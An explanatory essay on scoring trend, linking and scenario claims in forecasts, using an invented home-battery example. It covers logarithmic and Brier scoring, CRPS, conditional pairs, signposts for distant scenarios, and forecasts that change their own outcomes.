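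## How to score trend and scenario claims separately

Cotra could check how her 2026 forecasts were doing because she wrote the time horizon and the tasks as separate claims and gave each task a probability. Most scenarios mix numbers and stories and give no probabilities. A grader can still separate the numbers from the stories, preferably before the results come in. The invented home battery forecast can serve as a test case. It predicts that the price will fall from $8,000 to $1,000 over ten years and that most households will own a battery as a result.

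### From a story to a list of claims

The grader starts by splitting the story into single claims and labelling each as a trend, scenario or linking claim. The grader includes the dull claims too, because a critic who picks claims afterwards can produce almost any score. Each claim then needs a date and a rule for deciding whether it came true.

*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) describes a useful check on wording called the "clairvoyance test". A question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will I fall in love?" fails, but "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes. "Most households will own one" also fails, because the clairvoyant would have to ask which country it refers to and whether a leased battery counts.

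Next, the forecaster gives each claim a probability, and the grader names a baseline, which is what a simple method would have predicted at the time. If battery prices had been falling 15% a year, extending that trend would give a price of about $1,600 in 2036, and the usual variation around the trend might mean a 20% chance of $1,000 or less. These figures and the others in the table are invented.

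| Claim for December 2036 | Kind | Source that decides | Forecast | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A standard home battery costs $1,000 or less | Trend | A named price survey | 80% | 20% |
| If it does, over half of households own or lease one | Linking | National housing survey | 60% | 15% |
| If it does not, over half of households own or lease one | Linking | National housing survey | 10% | 5% |
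| Power companies sell households under a tenth of what they sold in 2026 | Scenario | National energy statistics | 5% | 1% |

Writing the claims out this way also exposes contradictions. The first three forecasts imply a 50% chance that most households will have a battery (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1), so a forecaster who separately put that chance at 70% would have to change at least one of the four numbers.

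Finally, someone other than the author should do the grading. In *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?* (2009), Hines assessed 107 forecasts for 2025 that he and two colleagues had published in 1997. He gave them an average of 4.05 out of 5, while more than a dozen fellow futurists gave them 3.42. One forecast was that energy use per person in advanced countries would fall to 66% of its 1990 level. Hines wrote that this would not happen if present trends continued, yet he marked it "on track" because he saw a growing public sense of limits. He blamed part of the disagreement on words such as "widespread" and "routine", and advised forecasters to define them.

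AI models can do much of the work of writing and resolving forecasting questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues built a system that uses language models for both tasks (*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, 2026). Such a system would suit a long scenario, but a person should still check the questions for vague wording before anyone forecasts.

### Scores for numbers

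For a trend claim, the most useful error is the logarithm of the ratio between forecast and outcome:

e = ln(forecast / outcome)

The error of the $1,000 forecast is −0.69 if the battery costs $2,000 and +0.69 if it costs $500. In dollars, the errors would be $1,000 and $500, although the forecast was off by a factor of two both times.

*Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) recommends using a logarithmic scale to score forecasts of epidemics, which also grow exponentially. It shows that the size of the logarithmic error equals the error in the average growth rate multiplied by the time elapsed. A grader can therefore divide this error by the number of years to compare forecasts with different horizons. Moore's 1965 projection was too high by a factor of two after ten years, an error of 0.07 a year. Kurzweil's forecast of a brain-scale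 computer was about 370 times too high after 20 years, an error of 0.30 a year, roughly four times Moore's.

On an ordinary scale, forecasters can score better by guessing low. If two forecasts miss a growth rate by 0.1 a year for ten years, one too low and one too high, the low forecast has 37% of the high one's error. For a rising quantity such as computing power, this favours people who expect slow progress, and for a falling cost it favours people who expect fast progress. When Bosse and Abbott's team rescored European COVID-19 forecasts on a logarithmic scale, the ranking of the models changed.

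A forecaster who gives a range needs a score for the whole range. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does this by looking at every possible threshold x. The forecast implies a probability F(x) that the outcome will be no higher than x. The grader squares the gap between that probability and what happened, then adds up the squares over all thresholds:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Here y is the outcome, and 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the outcome was no higher than x and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

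Suppose a forecaster gives the battery a 25% chance of costing $500, a 50% chance of costing $1,000 and a 25% chance of costing $2,000, and it costs $2,000. On a scale of doublings, the ranges from $500 to $1,000 and from $1,000 to $2,000 each have a width of one. For any threshold within the first range, the forecaster gave a 25% chance that the price would be at or below it, so that range adds 0.25², or about 0.06. In the second range that chance was 75%, which adds 0.75², or about 0.56. The total is 0.625, compared with 1 for someone who forecast only $1,000. If the battery had cost $1,000, the first forecaster would have scored 0.125 and the second 0.

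*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) describes CRPS as the most popular score for numerical quantities in meteorology. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) criticises it for favouring outcomes near the middle of the forecast, however little probability the forecaster gave them. For example, a forecaster might give equal chances to the battery costing $300 or $3,000 and rule out every other price. A price of $1,000 would then get exactly the same CRPS as $300. The logarithmic score would penalise the forecast heavily, because it uses only the probability given to the actual outcome. It also ranks forecasters the same way whether they work in dollars or in logarithms.

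Scores of this kind are a poor test of how well someone forecasts extreme outcomes. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof that for any forecast there is another with a very different tail and almost the same expected score. A good record of forecasting prices and benchmark scores is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster has the right probability for something like the AI takeover in Kokotajlo's scenarios.

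### Scores for events

The Brier score for a yes-or-no claim is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Like CRPS, it is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. John McCarthy, who later proposed the community computer utility, was the first to define this property clearly, in 1956.

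Some reasonable-looking formulas are not proper. Suppose a forecaster believes a claim has a 70% chance of coming true. The expected Brier penalty is 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so the forecaster does better by saying 70%. If the grader used the plain distance between forecast and outcome instead of its square, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so the forecaster would do better by exaggerating.

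The logarithmic score is ln p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is 0 when p is 1 and falls without limit as p approaches 0. To compare a forecaster with the baseline, the grader subtracts the baseline's score from the forecaster's. If the forecaster gave 80% to something that happened and the baseline gave it 20%, the difference is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If an event happens, a forecast of 1% instead of 10% worsens the Brier score only from 0.81 to 0.98, but it doubles the logarithmic penalty, from −2.3 to −4.6. A forecaster who called the event impossible scores minus infinity. Many of the political experts in Tetlock's early research would have received that score, since events they called certain happened only 80% of the time.

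Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, no matter how much data the grader has. The grader should therefore choose the score before seeing the results, and should avoid the logarithmic score if one careless forecast of 0% would outweigh all the others.

### Splitting the score of a whole story

The logarithmic score has one property that suits scenarios especially well. The chance of a whole story is a product of conditional chances, and a logarithm turns that product into a sum:

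ln P(trend and scenario) = ln P(trend) + ln P(scenario given trend)

When the trend and the scenario both come true, the score for the whole story equals the trend claim's score plus the linking claim's score. If the trend holds but the scenario fails, the scores still add up this way, but the linking claim's score uses the chance of failure.

Suppose Anna gives the battery price an 80% chance of reaching $1,000, and a 60% chance that most households will buy if it does. Ben gives the same two claims 50% and 96%. Multiplying each pair gives both of them a 48% chance for the whole battery story. The price then reaches $1,000, but most households don't buy. On the whole story, Anna and Ben get the same Brier score, 0.48², or about 0.23. The separate logarithmic scores show that Anna was more accurate about both the price and the buyers.

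| What happens | Anna: trend | Anna: link | Anna: total | Ben: trend | Ben: link | Ben: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price falls, most households buy | −0.22 | −0.51 | −0.73 | −0.69 | −0.04 | −0.73 |
| Price falls, most do not buy | −0.22 | −0.92 | −1.14 | −0.69 | −3.22 | −3.91 |
| Price does not fall | −1.61 | no score | −1.61 | −0.69 | no score | −0.69 |

If everything comes true, the totals are equal, as they should be for two people who gave the story the same chance. Ben wins if the price stays high, because he doubted it would fall.

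A grader can also use separate Brier scores, but they do not add up to the score for the whole. If the full story came true, Anna's two Brier scores would total 0.20 and Ben's 0.25, even though both had given the full story a 48% chance. The ranking would depend on how the grader had divided the story. Polson and Zantedeschi (2025) prove in *Entropy-Regularized Inference* that the logarithmic score is the only one, apart from changes of scale, that gives the same result whether a forecast is made all at once or in stages. The proof assumes that the score is strictly proper and depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

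Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, found a related advantage of the logarithmic rule in prediction markets that pay traders according to a scoring rule. Someone who bets that households will buy batteries *if* the price falls has expressed no opinion about whether it will fall, so the bet shouldn't change the market's probability of a price fall. The logarithmic rule is the only one that always leaves that probability unchanged.

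### Conditions that never occur

Linking claims are conditional forecasts, and the forecasting platform Metaculus has offered a format for them. *Introducing Conditional Pairs* explains that forecasters give one probability for the second event if the first happens and another if it does not, and that the platform scores only the forecast whose condition is met. Its example links the market share of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, to the stock market value of Google's parent company, Alphabet. *Predict P(A|B) & P(A|B') With New Conditional Pairs* explains that two people can agree about each event on its own and still disagree about how one affects the other.

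A grader can ignore the branch that did not occur without giving forecasters a reason to misstate their probabilities. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) includes a proof that a score which is proper for ordinary forecasts stays proper when used this way. But the proof concerns how often the two events occur together, whereas a linking claim is about whether one causes the other. Blackouts might make batteries popular, which might lead to larger factories that cut the price to $1,000. A forecaster who had given mass ownership a 90% chance at that price would score very well, even though low prices had not caused the ownership. To test the cause, a grader would need a case in which the price changed for an unrelated reason, such as when one country dropped its import tariff on batteries and its neighbour did not.

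A more common problem is that the condition never occurs. If each condition has a 20% chance, a forecaster needs five linking claims on average to get one result. A claim about $1,000 batteries gets no score even if the battery costs $1,050. A forecaster can reduce this problem by giving a probability of mass ownership for each of several price bands, such as under $500, $500 to $1,000, $1,000 to $2,000 and above $2,000. Exactly one of those forecasts will get a score, whatever the price. This takes more work, and the forecasts for the other bands still go untested.

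### Signposts for distant scenarios

A scenario for 2050 cannot be checked directly until then. Scoblic and Tetlock propose clusters of short-term questions whose answers indicate which future is becoming more likely. They used a RAND report with four scenarios for China in 2050, from "Triumphant" to "Imploding". Their questions for "Triumphant" included whether China would control the disputed island of Itu Aba at the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its global television network would have more weekly African viewers than Voice of America.

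A signpost is useful if it is much more likely in one future than in the others. If a forecaster gives Triumphant China a 25% chance, and a signpost is three times as likely in that future as in the rest, seeing it should raise the chance to 50%. China did not take the island, and its economy grew by about 5% in 2023, so both answers made Triumphant China less likely. The television question shows how a signpost can mislead. In March 2025 the US government put nearly all of Voice of America's staff on leave, which could have let the Chinese network overtake it without gaining any viewers.

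Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) tried a version of this method in *Future Indices*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They broke three scenarios for 2025 into measurable quantities and asked a crowd, mostly graduate students, to forecast them. They then compared each forecast with a projection from past data and divided the difference by the width of the projection's confidence interval. For trade between the United States and China in 2021, the crowd forecast $505 billion, which was $142 billion below the projection. The interval was $156 billion wide, so the departure from trend was 0.9.

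The crowd was wrong, but the baseline projection implied about $647 billion, close to the roughly $656 billion in goods that the two countries traded. Without that projection, a reader could not have known that the crowd's judgement had made this forecast worse.

Page and colleagues reported that their results depended heavily on the weights. A simple average of their four measures of tension between the two countries gave a departure of 0.6. Giving trade half the weight and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace a tenth raised it to 0.8. This was one reason they chose not to combine everything into one number per scenario. A grader who wants a single number should fix the weights in advance and also publish the separate scores, as the AI 2027 team did with its pace multiplier.

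One of their scenarios, "Tense Economic-Security Balance", got the overall direction right. In it, tensions with China rise while the AI industry booms, and both happened by 2025. But the scenario also included deep divisions between the Defense Department and the AI industry. In July 2025, the department instead awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested a way to choose good signposts. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and its risks and three skilled general forecasters. They asked each person which earlier events would most change their estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They used the answers to write 75 questions with exact rules for resolving them. One resolves "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems in some country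 do any of several listed things, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year.

Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds. A question's "value of information" combines the two, so a question about an event that would be shocking but almost certainly won't happen scores low. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. For instance, the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor over the Turing test provided 0.27% of the maximum possible information, compared with 1.68% for a question about revenue from deep learning.

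The ninefold improvement started from a very low figure. Even the best question, about an AI disaster with many deaths and an ineffectual response, provided only 6.34% of the maximum. The ratings also describe how eight people *expected* to change their minds, and nobody can check whether they will until the questions start to resolve in 2030. The main question will take longer to resolve. Metaculus has opened conditional pairs based on the study, and its *Conditional Trees* (2024) gives the series an end date of 1 July 2100.

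### A record without probabilities

The State of AI Report, an annual review of AI research and business, has one of the longest public records of graded AI forecasts. Each edition ends with predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them and gives a reason for each grade. The predictions' wording never changes after publication. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The hit rate was 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right predictions.

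They also grade their own predictions and advise readers to be suspicious of the partial grades. Those grades cover several errors, including a threshold that was nearly reached and "the right trend through the wrong actor". A trend claim that narrowly failed therefore earns the same half credit as one that held while its scenario failed. Labelling the trend and the scenario in advance would have distinguished these cases. The distinction matters more now because five of the ten predictions from 2025 were partly right.

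The predictions also lack probabilities, so the hit rate can't show whether the authors were overconfident. Muehlhauser found the same problem with older forecasts. The authors argue that a coin toss is the wrong comparison because most of their predictions concern unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. That is reasonable, but nobody recorded what probability a simple baseline would have assigned to those events.

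An analysis by subject in July 2026 appears to contradict the idea that trends are easier to predict than scenarios. Predictions about industry, which covered products, adoption and what companies would do, scored 75% with half credit, while those about hardware scored 44%. The category names obscure the reason, which is that the hardware predictions included mergers between chip companies and the stock market value of the equipment maker ASML. Predictions about geopolitics scored lower, at 38%, but there were only four. The six about policy scored 67%.

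Many of the misses predicted the right direction but too early a date. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. They marked it a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls. A grader who records the date as a separate claim can give credit for the direction and still mark the date wrong.

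### Scenarios as rehearsal

Many scenario planners would object to scoring scenarios. They think people can judge whether a scenario is plausible, but the future holds too many possibilities for anyone to give it a meaningful probability. They use scenarios to challenge people's assumptions and let them practise decisions. Herman Kahn wrote scenarios to provide "ersatz experience" of nuclear war, because there was no history to learn from. Hines ended his own grading exercise with the lesson that "utility still trumps accuracy". People may ignore a correct forecast or make a useful decision because of a wrong one.

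Scoblic and Tetlock reply that governments cannot prepare for everything. In RAND's scenarios, China rises, stagnates or collapses, and a planner with a limited budget needs to know which is most likely. A vivid story can also make an unlikely future seem probable, as Tversky and Kahneman's experiments showed. Scoblic and Tetlock would keep scenarios to help planners imagine possible futures and add forecasts to show which one to prepare for first. Tetlock and Scoblic continued the argument with commentators in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (*Foresight*, 2021).

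The planners' objection holds for a set of contrasting scenarios that nobody has ranked. At most one of RAND's four can happen, so it makes no sense to count the other three as failed forecasts. The objection doesn't apply to a single dated story that its author presents as the likely course of events, such as Aschenbrenner's national AI project. It doesn't apply to Hines's forecasts either, because the clients who sponsored them had insisted on a best guess. Researchers can also test whether scenarios are useful by comparing how well organisations coped with a crisis when they had rehearsed a similar one and when they hadn't.

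### Claims that move together

A long list of graded claims can contain less evidence than its length suggests, because the scores may be correlated. If the scores of n claims have an average correlation of r, they carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)·r) independent claims. With a correlation of 0.3, the 15 numerical predictions in the February 2026 review of AI 2027 would carry about as much information as three independent ones. The true correlation is unknown, but it is unlikely to be zero because seven of those predictions were about computing.

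The grader can reduce double counting by making each claim conditional on the earlier ones, so that each logarithmic score covers only what that claim adds. This quickly becomes unmanageable for a story with dozens of claims, so it is easier to group claims that share a cause, such as the price of chips, and give each group one score.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published forecast can also affect the event it describes. Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability p of an AI accident, and the government takes more precautions when p is higher, so the actual chance of an accident is 0.6 − 0.5p. Without any warning, the chance is 60%. If the forecaster publishes 60%, the chance drops to 30%, so the forecast is wrong because the government acted on it. The only accurate forecast is 40%, since 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

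The usual scores no longer reward the accurate answer. In this example, the forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by publishing 42.5%, because exaggerating slightly makes the accident rarer and therefore easier to predict. A forecast can also make an event more likely. If a confident prediction that a company will dominate its market attracts investment, it may help the company do so, and the forecaster then gets a good score.

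The forecaster could instead give two probabilities, one that assumes the government acts and one that assumes it doesn't. That removes most of the incentive to exaggerate, but the warning goes untested whenever the government acts. The AI 2027 forecasters' dates now assume no deliberate slowdown, so those dates would go untested if the forecasters' story helped persuade governments to slow AI down.
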